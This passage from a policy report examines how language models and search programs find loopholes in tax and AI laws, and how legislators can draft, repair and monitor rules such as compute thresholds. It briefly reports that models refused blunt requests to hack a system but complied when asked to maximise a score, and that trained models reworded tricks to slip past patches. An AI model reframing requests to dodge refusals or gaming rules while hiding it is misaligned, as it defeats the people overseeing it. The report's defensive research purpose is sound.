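This is better evidence of discovery than SocioHack's historical set, because the model apparently had no published answer to recall. But it is one strategy out of 72, and the prompt supplied the relevant sections of the tax code. A drafting office can also supply the relevant sections, since it knows which text it wants to test.

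Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all their models in these two studies. No newer scores on the puzzles or the tax strategies appear to be public. The low scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, but they show that success on famous loopholes doesn't guarantee success on unfamiliar ones.

A different approach is to use a conventional search program for the planning. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, translated a selection of company and tax rules into computer code by hand. Their program then built thousands of corporate structures for an imaginary American technology company with subsidiaries in several countries. All the structures they compared did the same business, so under a neutral tax system their profits after tax should have been almost equal. Instead, the structures fell into groups with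 sharply different profits, and the most profitable group relied unusually often on two Dutch tax provisions.

Further analysis revealed an Irish company, managed from Bermuda, that licensed a patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it onwards. This is the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which multinationals used for about two decades to avoid billions of dollars in tax. The program rediscovered it under favourable conditions, because Fratrič and colleagues already knew the scheme and had chosen laws that made it possible. Unlike with a language model, anyone can check which rule justified each step. The hand translation is the bottleneck, and the language models they tried weren't good enough to do it.

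*From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) comes closest to a trial on ordinary legislation. It describes using Meta's Llama 3.3 to flag vague terms, circular references, contradictory clauses and possible loopholes in Greek laws. Flagging a vague word is much easier than working out how a company could exploit it, and legislators may have chosen the word deliberately.

### Drafting as a zero-sum game

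SocioHack alternates between exploit and patch, which resembles the zero-sum game that Yew and Demirchyan propose as a model of drafting. In their terms, a regulation lays out a "primal path" for following its rules and, through what it leaves out, a "dual path" for avoiding them. The drafter chooses a text, and the firm responds with the strategy that suits it best. The drafter should therefore choose the text that limits the damage from the firm's *best* response:

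minimise, over all texts, the maximum harm over all strategies.

The following table applies this to the duty to assess a model before extensive internal use. The harm scores, from 0 to 10, are invented.

| The duty applies when | Firm calls the use a pilot | Firm gives 99 employees thousands of agents | Firm approves the model's actions unread | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use is "extensive" | 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
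| More than 100 employees use the model | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| The model can change important code without approval | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Counting employees is slightly worse than "extensive" because the firm will choose the second strategy, even though the new wording lowers the total harm from 16 to 11. The third wording is the best of the three, and the drafter can see from its remaining weakness what to repair next. An office that only counts how many loopholes it has closed could easily choose the wrong text.

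The drafter could win the game as stated by banning all internal use, because that would leave no loophole. A useful version of the game must also count the harm to honest firms. Fratrič and colleagues do this for tax rules by subtracting the harm of blocking legitimate behaviour from the benefit of blocking avoidance.

Researchers can also let several artificial players compete. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulated lawsuits in which each side could demand documents, file motions, seek sanctions or offer a settlement. Some players learned to exhaust their opponents with costly demands that the procedure allowed. A small program trained by trial and error won 74% of its games, while OpenAI's GPT-4o won 43% (settlements count as half a win). A general language model therefore isn't necessarily the best player. However, the study's measure of exploitation flagged at least 96% of games for every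 type of player, including one that followed simple handwritten rules, so it can't distinguish abusive from ordinary litigation very well.

### A procedure for a drafting office

An office should give the model the full draft, every law the draft refers to, the statement of purpose and a description of one affected party at a time. The office should then ask the model for a plan that maximises a concrete outcome, such as a developer's revenue after compliance costs and fines. Liu and colleagues found that models often refused a blunt request to "hack this system" but almost never refused to maximise a score.

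The office can also measure how much the search misses by planting flaws in a copy of the draft, as Sadler and Sherburn did. If the search finds six of ten planted flaws, the office should assume that the search has missed a substantial share of the real ones too.

The next step is to collect many independent plans, with varied roles, instructions and models. Small changes to the instructions can decide the result. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) tested GPT-4o on a known inconsistency in US tax law, under which the same couple could exclude either $500,000 or $375,000 of profit on a house. GPT-4o found the inconsistency with only one of three prompting strategies.

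Drafters of AI laws face a conflict of interest that tax drafters don't, because the law will regulate the companies that sell the best models. Using models from several developers makes it less likely that drafters will miss a loophole because one model is biased toward its developer. An office that wants to keep an unpublished bill confidential could run an open-weight model on its own computers. In SocioHack, even a model with 4 billion parameters found about 52% of the historical loopholes after training.

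The office then has to remove duplicates. Liu and colleagues used software to delete strategies with nearly identical meanings, but the same trick can appear in different words. A lawyer should group the remaining strategies by the clause and mechanism each one uses.

An expert must check every remaining candidate and should apply the three tests described earlier, for wording, purpose and economic sense. Models are poor substitutes for an expert at this stage. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked models to grade invented tax strategies, the models' grades correlated only weakly to moderately with an expert's (0.30 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement), and Claude Sonnet 4 graded half of the strategies too generously.

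Experts may disagree, which is useful information in itself. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, score a text by how much readers disagree about particular cases. In its simplest form, if a share *p* of readers think that the text permits a case, the score for that case is

4 × p × (1 − p),

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. Suppose ten lawyers consider whether a developer that sells a "preview" to 200 companies has deployed its model under SB 53. If seven say no and three say yes, the score is 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.84, and the clause needs work. Dong and colleagues found that simulated readers gave scores that correlated with human disagreement, but they tested this in only one area, university speech rules. Simply asking a model how ambiguous a text was failed on examples designed to mislead it.

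After repairing a clause, the office should test cases just inside and just outside the clause's new boundary. *Penumbra* (Rhodes, 2026) automates this for rules that AI agents must follow in finance and health care. The program edits an answer a few words at a time until the combined verdict of two model evaluators changes, then saves one version with each verdict. It produced 144 pairs for 60 financial rules, and the two versions in a pair differ by a median of 14 words. No human panel has checked the pairs, so a drafter should ask a lawyer to review the verdicts.

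Finally, the office should rerun the whole search, since fixing one loophole can create another. It could stop when two runs in a row find no serious loophole that experts confirm, and search again if a much better model appears before the vote.

### The reviewers' load

Suppose an office collects 600 plans and has 60 candidate loopholes left after removing duplicates. The number of real loopholes among them depends on the precision of the search.

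| Share of candidates that are real | Real loopholes among 60 | Expert hours per real loophole, at 1 hour per check | At 9 hours per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91%, as SocioHack reported | 55 | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| 31%, as for o1-preview's tax strategies | 18 | 3.3 | 29 |
| 10%, a pessimistic assumption | 6 | 10 | 90 |

The 60 checks would take 60 hours in total at one hour each, or 540 hours at nine hours each. Blair-Stanek and colleagues needed at least nine hours to construct and verify a tax strategy from vague public sources, so checking a plan that is already written should often be quicker. But outside tax lawyers can charge over $1,000 an hour, and at that rate 540 hours of review would cost more than half a million dollars.

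The 91% figure is too high for a new draft. SocioHack used rules with several known loopholes each, so a plausible strategy had a good chance of matching one. A well-drafted bill has fewer loopholes, so a larger share of the candidates will be false. The office could save time by giving every candidate a short first reading and reserving the full check for those that would do the most harm.

### When firms run the same search

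A company can use the same method to find loopholes and keep them to itself. A frontier developer might search with a model it hasn't released, while the drafters have to use public models.

Researchers have tried to limit the danger from their own work. Liu and colleagues used loopholes that regulators had already patched and withheld detailed strategies that might work against current rules. Blair-Stanek and colleagues published only 5 of their 36 tax strategies but gave all of them to the US tax authority. These precautions make misuse less convenient but can't prevent it, since the general method is public and works with models anyone can download. A drafting office should likewise keep an unrepaired loophole confidential for a while, but it should publish its findings after the text is adopted. Otherwise, it could use secrecy to hide concessions to industry.

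A more basic worry is that firms will discover loopholes faster than legislatures can close them. A firm can start searching on the day a bill appears and needs only one loophole that works, while the legislature has to find all the serious ones, agree on a repair and pass it. Even when the gap was public knowledge, as with the one that the Hugging Face intrusion exposed in SB 53, legislators took months to produce a bill. Better models will also keep finding flaws that the drafters' models missed.

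But legislators also have advantages. They can search a draft for loopholes before anyone else has seen it, add broad standards that catch unforeseen tactics, and let an agency update a definition without a new law. Because California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions, the same fix could work in all three states. A model makes a loophole easier to find, but to exploit one, a firm may still have to create a subsidiary, divide a training run or move staff abroad, and then convince a court that the arrangement is lawful.

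These advantages only help legislators who use them. If drafting offices keep working as they do now while companies adopt automated search, the companies will probably find loopholes first. The danger is greatest for precise rules that no official can correct, such as the compute thresholds in the three state laws.

Some loopholes may also be too complicated for anyone to notice. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI system told to seek "maximum profit legally" will find some tricks "beyond human comprehension". Experts can't confirm such a loophole and drafters can't repair it. A firm would also struggle to explain the trick to a judge, but it would only have to do so if someone noticed the trick and challenged it in court.

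A company might also exploit a loophole without meaning to. The model in SocioHack was not told to look for loopholes, and a company could similarly train an agent simply to reduce costs or speed up releases. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that even training for good scores on legal compliance tests could produce systems that exploit loopholes in ways that are hard to detect. An investigator who looked for a memo proposing to avoid the law would find only an instruction to improve results. Documented intent, the fourth grade on the evidence scale, would then be much harder to establish unless the company had kept the agent's plans and a record of who approved them.

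## Repairing a clause with tools from tax law and legal drafting

Forbidding the particular trick that a review has found may not close the loophole. In the SocioHack experiment, trained models often kept the trick and reworded it to fit the patch. Tax authorities face the same problem because advisers study every new tax rule for ways around it. Many countries therefore have broad anti-avoidance rules that cover schemes their drafters did not foresee, and some also require advisers to report new schemes early.

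### Britain's double reasonableness test

British courts used to read tax law literally. In a 1936 case about the Duke of Westminster, the judges held that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible. Since 1981, courts have been more willing to look at linked transactions as a whole and consider the purpose of a tax rule, but clear wording can still bind them. *Tax avoidance* (2012), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, cites a 2011 case in which a judge reluctantly let taxpayers keep benefits that Parliament "cannot possibly have intended".

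The UK Parliament's *Finance Act 2013* (2013) added a general anti-abuse rule (GAAR), which applies only if an arrangement meets two tests:

- It is reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was "the main purpose, or one of the main purposes".
- The arrangement is abusive, meaning that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action".

Under the second test, which lawyers call "double reasonableness", a judge asks whether anyone could reasonably consider the scheme reasonable, rather than whether it was reasonable. If eight of ten experienced tax advisers consider a scheme unreasonable but the other two have a sensible basis for disagreeing, the GAAR doesn't apply.

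The court must consider whether the scheme's result fits the policy behind the tax rules, whether the scheme has contrived steps, and whether it exploits a shortcoming in the law. One warning sign is a tax loss much larger than the real loss, unless lawmakers expected that result. The investment fund scheme that o1-preview devised would be an example, with an $80 tax loss and no real loss. It counts in the taxpayer's favour if the scheme follows an established practice that the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), had already accepted.

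HMRC has the burden of proof. According to the magazine Tax Adviser, three members of an advisory panel give an opinion on each scheme that HMRC refers to them. If the GAAR applies, HMRC makes a "just and reasonable" adjustment that removes the tax advantage.

The panel doesn't always condemn a scheme. To help people recognise arrangements that may not be abusive, HMRC published an opinion by the GAAR Advisory Panel (2022) on the repayment of a company loan. The rule is still in use, since the GAAR Advisory Panel (2026) issued an opinion in July on a scheme for disguising pay. But we can't tell from either opinion how many schemes the GAAR has deterred.

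### America's economic substance doctrine

American courts developed their own test over many years, and Congress wrote it into section 7701(o) of the tax code through the *Health Care and Education Reconciliation Act of 2010*. A transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from federal income tax, *and* the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. This "and" helps the government, because the taxpayer loses by failing either condition. It has the opposite effect in SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, where the state must show that every condition is met, which helps the developer.

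A taxpayer whose transaction fails the economic substance test must pay the tax plus a penalty of 20%, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction, according to Tax Controversy 360's *IRS Changes Position on Approval for Assertion of Codified Economic Substance Doctrine* (2022). Liability for the penalty is strict, so relying on a lawyer's advice is no defence.

These penalties are smaller than they sound. Suppose a scheme saves $100 million in tax, and ignore fees and interest. A company that discloses the scheme gains $100 million if it succeeds and loses $20 million if it fails, so it is worth trying unless the chance of failure exceeds 100/120, or 83%. Without disclosure, the loss is $40 million and the threshold is 100/140, or 71%.

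The lower penalty may not persuade companies to disclose either. If disclosure raises the chance of failure from 30% to 60%, the expected gain falls from $58 million to $28 million, so the company does better by staying silent. A government that wants to hear about schemes therefore needs a separate rule requiring companies to disclose them.

The best recent test of the doctrine is *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), a federal appeals case in the Tenth Circuit about a telecommunications company. A 2017 law taxed certain profits of a foreign subsidiary only if the subsidiary had an American shareholder on the last day of its tax year. In 2018, Liberty Global created $4.8 billion of artificial profits in a Belgian subsidiary, then sold the subsidiary to its own British parent company before the year ended. It treated its $2.4 billion gain on the sale as a dividend from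 those profits and used a deduction for foreign dividends to cancel the gain.

The Treasury issued a regulation to close the gap. Liberty Global paid the tax due under the regulation, then sued for a refund of almost $110 million. The trial court held the regulation invalid because the Treasury had skipped the required public consultation, so the government relied on the economic substance doctrine instead. Liberty Global conceded that the first three of its four steps had not meaningfully changed its economic position and had no substantial purpose except tax. The government didn't dispute that the company had followed the wording of the tax code. The appeals court still refused the refund in April 2026, because the doctrine applies to an attempt "to obtain a benefit not intended by Congress".

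The broad rule worked in this case, after the patch had failed. The scheme is at grade 5 on the five-step evidence scale, an official finding of avoidance. But Liberty Global planned it eight years after Congress codified the doctrine, so the doctrine didn't deter everyone.

An AI law could likewise test whether an arrangement changed what the model can do and whether it had a substantial purpose other than avoiding the law. If two companies split a training run only to stay below a threshold, the finished model is no different and the arrangement fails. Distillation usually passes, because it produces a smaller model that is cheaper to run. A rule against artificial arrangements therefore can't replace a better threshold when the loophole also has engineering benefits.

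### Making promoters disclose their schemes

The UK introduced its Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) rules in 2004. Anyone who designs or sells certain types of scheme must tell HMRC, which issues a reference number. Each customer then puts the number on their tax return. Because avoidance is hard to define, DOTAS relies on more mechanical signs called hallmarks, such as the use of standard documents for every customer.

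The EU directive DAC6 created a similar duty for cross-border arrangements. Advisers, or in some cases taxpayers, must report these arrangements within 30 days, and member states share the reports with each other.

DOTAS helped the government change the law faster. According to the National Audit Office, promoters disclosed 2,289 schemes in the first eight years, and HMRC initiated 93 changes to tax law to reduce avoidance. The large accountancy firms became less active, but smaller promoters kept designing more than 100 new versions a year. Auditors found no evidence that people were using fewer schemes.

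Enforcement was also weak. Between 2007 and 2012, HMRC opened 365 enquiries into suspected failures to disclose and imposed 11 penalties of £5,000 each. A promoter could escape a penalty by getting a lawyer's opinion that it didn't have to disclose. The government has since strengthened the rules, and Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Issues Guidance on Avoidance Scheme Penalties* (2026) reports that HMRC has been able to impose these penalties directly since March 2026.

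Avoidance seems to have fallen in the long run. HMRC estimated its cost at £5 billion in 2010–11, and its *Tax gaps* (2025) puts it at £0.7 billion in 2023–24. But in between, HMRC changed its methods and Parliament passed several other measures, so we can't credit the fall to DOTAS or the GAAR. HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2020 to 2021)* still counted about 31,000 individual users, roughly two thirds of whom had used a scheme before. The evidence on DAC6 is thinner. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors complained that the EU had no common way to measure whether its rules against corporate tax avoidance worked.

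A tribunal decision in July 2026 depended on the word "the". A firm called Property118 sold landlords a way to move their rental properties into a company. It had to disclose the scheme if "the main purpose" was a tax advantage or if people would be unlikely to use the scheme without one. The tribunal found two main purposes, to save tax and to avoid refinancing mortgages. Saving tax was therefore only one of the main purposes, and the firm won. The GAAR's wording, "or one of the main purposes", would have avoided this result.

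*Property118's tribunal win* (Tax Policy Associates, 2026) argues that the second alternative should have covered a scheme with several main purposes, but the tribunal rejected it in one paragraph for essentially the same reasons as the first. Tax Policy Associates is hardly neutral, having exposed the scheme in 2023, and the decision doesn't bind other tribunals. Still, HMRC had demanded disclosure in February 2024, so it took more than two years to decide whether the firm had to disclose anything under rules meant to give early warning.

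A disclosure duty for AI could use hallmarks that a developer can check in its own records. For example, it might have to notify the regulator if:

- another company did part of the training;
- the model learned from the output of a model above the compute threshold;
- the developer stopped a training run within 10% of the threshold.

Many honest developers would meet one of these conditions, so the notice should be short and should not imply wrongdoing. The duty to notify should fall on the developer, not its lawyers. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that DAC6 could not require lawyers to notify other advisers about a client's arrangement, because this violated professional secrecy.

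### Five tools for the drafter

A *purpose clause* guides a court's choice between readings when the wording is unclear. California's SB 53 has a statement of purpose in its findings, but a stronger version would instruct courts to interpret the definitions according to that purpose. A purpose clause rarely overrides clear words or a precise number, as the British judge's reluctant decision shows.

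*Conditions joined by "or"* give a regulator several ways to apply a rule, so a firm must avoid all of them to escape it. Property118 suggests that each condition should test for something clearly different. If a tribunal can decide both on the same facts, the second adds little.

*Aggregation* means adding together things that a firm could otherwise separate. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue but not their compute. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on large online platforms, explicitly forbids companies from splitting their services to get around its numerical thresholds. The AI Act has no such rule for training runs, but one would be easy to add.

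A *qualitative backstop* covers cases that a numerical threshold misses. Pistillo and Villalobos note that a May 2024 draft of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The final version replaced this with compute and cost thresholds, which removed the bill's main protection against distillation.

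*Delegated power* lets an agency update a rule without a new law. The final version of SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold starting in 2027. An agency using this power must still follow the required procedure. The Treasury quickly closed the loophole Liberty Global used, but lost in the trial court because it had not consulted the public.

The EU's AI Act already has more of these tools than SB 53.

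| Tool | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause | Yes, but innovation and safety can conflict | Yes, in the findings |
| Alternatives joined by "or" | A model can qualify by its capabilities or by a Commission decision | Compute alone decides which models the law covers |
| Aggregation | Counts compute from successive stages of training | Counts affiliates' revenue and the compute from earlier training |
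| Qualitative backstop | The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 | None |
| Power to update | The Commission can change the figure | A state department can only recommend changes |
| Text on circumvention | Preamble on output from abroad; fines for misclassifying a system to circumvent the high-risk rules | None |

The preamble's warning about circumvention concerns only firms that run a system outside the EU and use its output inside the EU. Yew and colleagues cite a view that the warning was meant to stop developers from moving abroad to avoid the Act, but think developers could still do this. A preamble also can't create a duty that isn't in the Act's articles.

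Neither the AI Act nor the three state laws have a general anti-avoidance rule, and no AI law elsewhere is known to have one. The fine for misclassification comes closest, but it covers only one tactic. The Commission could also invoke the general principle of EU law that nobody may rely on EU rules for abusive ends. The EU's highest court has applied this principle to farm subsidies and taxes, but no court has yet applied it to the AI Act. The principle requires proof that the firm formally complied with a rule but defeated its purpose, and that the firm artificially created the conditions for an advantage.

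### Writing a rule as computer code

Drafters can also check a clause by turning it into a program. Catala, a programming language from the French research institute Inria, is designed for this. Statutes usually set out a general rule and then its exceptions, and Catala programs have the same structure. A lawyer and a programmer work through the statute together, placing each piece of code beside the sentence it represents. If two exceptions apply to the same case and neither has priority, the program reports a conflict.

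Denis Merigoux and colleagues, who developed Catala, translated the French rules on family benefits into Catala and reported in 2021 that they had found an error in the official software. Although the error was not in the law itself, the exercise shows that the method makes people read a legal text closely.

Writing a law as code is a good way to find flaws like SB 53's penalty gap. A simple program needs to know only whether a company that fails to report an incident is above the compute threshold and whether it is above the revenue threshold. Running all four combinations would reveal the one in which the company must report but faces no civil penalty for failing to. A drafter could then decide whether that was intended.

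Code is much worse at exposing a rule that serves its purpose badly. If a distilled model took 4 × 10^25 operations to train, the program correctly outputs that SB 53 doesn't cover it. The program can't flag this as a bad result unless someone also specifies what a good one would be. Fratrič and colleagues did this for tax by assuming that companies doing the same business should keep about the same profit. An AI version might assume that equally capable models should have the same duties, but then someone would have to measure capability.

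A programmer who codes a clause about "extensive" internal use has to decide what the vague word "extensive" means. This is useful if the programmer reports the decision to the drafters, but dangerous if the decision stays hidden in the code.

### Repairing a compute threshold

Suppose a draft law applies to "anyone who develops a model trained with more than 10^26 operations". The drafter tests it on three imaginary cases:

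- *The splitters.* Company A trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations. Company B adds 5 × 10^25 and sells the result. They have different owners but agreed on the plan beforehand.
- *The distiller.* A company buys access to another developer's model, which took 3 × 10^26 operations, and has it write training text. It then trains a smaller model on that text with 4 × 10^25 operations. The result is as capable as an ordinary model at the threshold.
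- *The small developer.* A university spin-off takes an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations and adjusts it with 10^22 more, so that it answers farmers' questions about crop diseases.

The law should cover the splitters and the distiller, but not the spin-off. The draft gets all three wrong or leaves them in doubt. Each splitter can say that it used fewer than 10^26 operations, the distiller is clearly below the threshold, and the spin-off arguably develops a model above it.

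The first tool is a **purpose clause** stating that the law should inform the state about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, with little burden on companies that don't build them. This helps a court decide against the splitters and in favour of the spin-off. It doesn't help against the distiller, because no court will treat 4 × 10^25 as more than 10^26.

To cover **linked steps**, the draft now counts all training that went into the model's weights, whoever did it, and treats companies acting on a common plan as one developer. This settles the case against both splitters, but it also worsens the spin-off's position, because its model clearly took more than 10^26 operations in total.

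The drafter therefore adds **a minimum contribution** of 10^25 operations. The spin-off's contribution is a thousandth of that. Company B might try to stay under the minimum by dividing its work among six contractors, each using about 8 × 10^24 operations, but the common-plan rule adds their operations together.

**Adding an "or" with a capability test** finally covers the distiller, because the law now also applies if the model is as capable as those above the threshold. The minimum contribution has to apply to both the compute test and the capability test. If it applied only to the compute test, the law would cover the spin-off again, since its adjusted model is about as capable as the original. To prevent the developer from choosing an easy test, the agency should decide whether a model qualifies, and the duties should start only after that decision.

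| Version | Splitters | Distiller | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number alone | Doubtful | Escapes | Doubtful |
| With a purpose clause | Probably covered | Escapes | Probably exempt |
| With linked steps | Covered | Escapes | Covered by mistake |
| With a minimum contribution | Covered | Escapes | Exempt |
| With "or" and a capability test | Covered | Covered after a decision | Exempt |

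**Power to update** doesn't change any of these results today, but it lets the agency move the figures as training methods improve.

**An anti-avoidance rule** covers ways of avoiding the law that the drafter missed. Suppose a company trains two models with 9 × 10^25 operations each and sells them only as a pair. Neither model is above the threshold or very capable alone, but together they perform as well as one much larger model. If the company split the model to avoid the law, the rule would let the agency treat the pair as one model. If the company split it because two specialised models are cheaper to run, the rule shouldn't apply, and the agency would have to extend the capability test to models that work together.

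The finished clause might read:

> The purpose of this Act is to inform the state about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, at little cost to companies that do not build them. Courts and the agency must interpret the Act to serve that purpose. The Act applies to a developer that carried out at least 10^25 of the operations used to train a model, if (a) training the model took more than 10^26 operations, including those used to train any earlier model whose weights it contains, or (b) the agency decides, after hearing the developer, that the model is as capable as current models that meet (a). Companies that belong to the same group or act on a common plan count as one developer. The agency may change these figures after consulting the public. The agency may disregard an arrangement if avoiding this Act was one of its main purposes and nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable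 way to develop a model.

This version is longer and still has weaknesses. A distiller that needed fewer than 10^25 operations would escape the clause until the agency lowered the minimum. So would someone who used very little compute to remove an open model's safeguards, although a law about frontier developers may be the wrong way to stop that person. The agency also has to find the distiller's model before testing it, so the clause works better with the disclosure duty described above.

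### Uncertainty and its remedies

Broad rules make it harder for firms to know what the law requires. When the Tenth Circuit declined to rehear *Liberty Global* in August 2026, three of its twelve judges dissented, objecting that the decision left too much to courts and the government when taxpayers needed clarity. Congress had limited the economic substance doctrine to transactions to which it is "relevant", and the dissenters wanted a separate test of relevance based on earlier cases. The US Tax Court had required a separate test in 2025. The Federal Tax Procedure Blog's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit (4/30/26)* (2026) sides with the majority and argues that the only threshold question is whether the older doctrine applies.

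The National Taxpayers Union Foundation (2026), which supported the company, complained that the tax authority had refused to publish guidelines on when it would use the doctrine. The criticism is fair even if the court was right about Liberty Global.

British lawyers raised a similar objection before the GAAR became law. The lawyer Graham Aaronson had proposed exempting any arrangement that could reasonably be seen as a reasonable choice among those the tax laws offer. The government's draft referred instead to a reasonable "course of action" (Hatjantonas, 2012). Macfarlanes' *The GAAR* (2012) warned that a filter based on reasonableness, rather than artificiality, could create considerable uncertainty for normal tax planning.

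The uncertainty would matter a great deal to an AI developer about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. *Advance rulings*, which tax authorities in many countries offer, can help. The developer describes its plan, and the agency says within a fixed time whether the law will apply. The ruling binds the agency as long as the developer's description was accurate. The agency should publish its rulings without the company's name, because secret rulings can turn into private exemptions.

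A broad power also makes it easier for an official to pursue an unpopular company, which was Neil Chilson's worry about SB 1047. Britain limits this danger with its review panel. According to HMRC (2020), its adjustments have no effect until it has completed the required procedure, and courts must take account of guidance that the panel has approved. A panel for AI law could work the same way, but it would be harder to staff because many people who understand frontier training work for the developers or hope to.

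Honest firms would also have more paperwork. After *Liberty Global*, the law firm Davis Polk advised companies to document their business reasons for each transaction at the time they make it. A developer that distils a model to save money would likewise need a dated note recording that reason. This is a small burden for a company with a large training budget, and the minimum contribution exempts everyone else.

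The harm to innovation could be greater. Distillation makes models cheaper and lets them run on ordinary computers, but developers might avoid it if it made regulators suspicious. A *safe harbour*, a list of practices that the agency promises not to challenge, would reduce this risk. For example, the agency could exempt distilled models that score far below frontier models on published tests. Some firms will design their models to only just qualify, so the agency should be able to amend the list for future models.

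If a court rejects a tax scheme after eight years, the company can still pay the tax with interest, but if a developer avoids a safety assessment and releases a dangerous model, a later assessment comes too late. An anti-avoidance rule enforced only through long lawsuits would therefore protect the public much less than it protects tax revenue, so early disclosure and advance rulings matter more for AI than for tax.

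## Watching for avoidance after a rule takes effect

The power to update a threshold is useful only if someone notices when firms are getting around the threshold. Before a rule applies, a regulator should decide what to measure and record how firms behave, because it can't collect that baseline later. It is already rather late to do this for the American compute threshold. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois use the same figure, so any model planned since then may reflect it.

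### What to measure

Four signs deserve a regular check, and each has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What to count | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A cluster just below a cutoff | Models by training compute, developers by revenue | Budgets and groups of chips come in standard sizes |
| Sudden relabelling | Releases called "experimental", "preview" or "update", before and after the rule | Developers may really be releasing more small updates |
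| Few filings | Reports received, compared with the number expected | The rule covers fewer firms than its drafters thought |
| Activity moved elsewhere | New subsidiaries, training contracts between companies, launches that skip a country | Taxes, electricity prices or some other law |

The easiest way to judge relabelling is to check what has stayed the same. Suppose a developer called two of its ten releases "experimental" last year and seven of ten this year, after a new law exempted experimental models. If those seven have as many paying customers as its ordinary releases used to have, probably only the label has changed.

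Regulators can't interpret a low number of filings unless they know how many to expect, which is why nobody could calculate a compliance rate for New York City's Local Law 144. SB 53 is easier to check. If five large developers each sent California a summary of their internal-use assessments every three months, the state would receive 20 a year. If it received only five, the developers might be relying on the clause's loose wording about schedules and assessments. The Office of Emergency Services could publish the count without revealing confidential information.

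A regulator has to look beyond its own territory to detect activity that has moved. If a developer stops offering a model in Europe, the developer appears to have left the market unless someone also checks whether a reseller now offers the same model there.

### How to measure a cluster

Economists often study clusters below a threshold with the *bunching* method. It began with taxes and has spread to welfare programmes, education and regulation, according to Kleven's (2016) review, *Bunching*. The method applies to two kinds of threshold. At a "kink", the burden of going further starts to rise faster, as when a higher tax rate applies to each extra dollar of income. At a "notch", the total burden jumps at once. Compute thresholds are notches because exceeding one by a single operation triggers the full set of duties.

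The method has four steps:

1. Sort the cases into bands by size. For training compute, each band should cover the same ratio, such as 8 × 10^24 to 10^25 and then 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^25.
2. Set aside the bands near the cutoff, where avoidance would distort the numbers.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the other bands and use it to predict how many cases the missing bands would normally contain.
4. Compare the prediction with the actual count.

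Suppose the curve predicts 4 models between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold, and analysts find 9. These numbers are invented. Five extra models might be an accident, so the analysts need to know how often chance alone would produce such a count. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently around a known average. With an average of 4, the chance of 9 or more is

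1 − e^(−4) × (4^0/0! + 4^1/1! + ... + 4^8/8!) ≈ 0.021,

or about 2%.

The 2% is the chance of seeing so many models if nobody is avoiding the law *and* the prediction of 4 is right. It doesn't mean there is a 98% chance of avoidance, because that chance also depends on how plausible avoidance was to begin with.

The evidence of avoidance is stronger if there are also fewer models than expected just above the threshold, because a developer that trims its training run to stay below 10^25 would otherwise have landed slightly above it. If the curve also predicts 4 models in the upper band, the chance of finding none is e^(−4), again about 2%. A cluster below the threshold without a shortage above it suggests some other cause.

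### Why the inference is weak for AI models

Kleven links the spread of the bunching method to the growing availability of government records. A tax authority can study millions of returns with exact incomes, but researchers who study AI models have a few dozen cases and rarely know each model's exact compute.

With so few models, the predicted number is itself uncertain. If the true average for the band is 6 instead of 4, the chance of finding 9 or more rises from 2% to 15%. The models also aren't fully independent. If one developer makes three models of similar size for one project, a single decision counts three times.

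The analysts can also fool themselves by searching for a cluster. If they check five separate bands and report the most striking one, they have about a 10% chance of reporting a "2%" result. They should name the band and the test in advance, as a developer should with its safety tests.

Undisclosed compute is a worse problem. Epoch AI's estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so its estimate for a model that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP could fall anywhere between about 4 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. The band in the example runs only from 8 × 10^24 to 10^25, so such estimates could hide a real cluster or produce a false one. Developers' own figures would be better, but the EU's 30% margin of error is also wider than the band.

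Firms may also be unable to hit a target precisely, which spreads a cluster out. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, which uses South African tax records, finds in simulations that conventional methods can then underestimate how strongly people respond and overstate how certain the estimate is. A developer worried about overshooting might stop at 7 × 10^24, outside the band that the analysts chose.

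Developers also have other reasons to build smaller models, such as lower running costs. To separate these reasons from avoidance, analysts can check whether the same cluster just below the threshold appears among models that were never for sale in Europe, or among models finished before the EU adopted the threshold. They can also run the same test at a figure with no legal meaning, such as 5 × 10^24.

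Even a clear cluster with a gap above it would be grade 3 on the evidence scale, behaviour consistent with avoidance. A regulator could use it to decide where to ask for documents. If those documents showed that a developer first planned to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and later cut this to 9.5 × 10^24 "to stay out of scope", the regulator could establish avoidance without the statistics.

### Chips built to fit an export limit

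The clearest case in AI policy of products designed to fit within a numerical limit comes from US export controls. The manufacturer published the products' specifications, so nobody needed statistics to find it.

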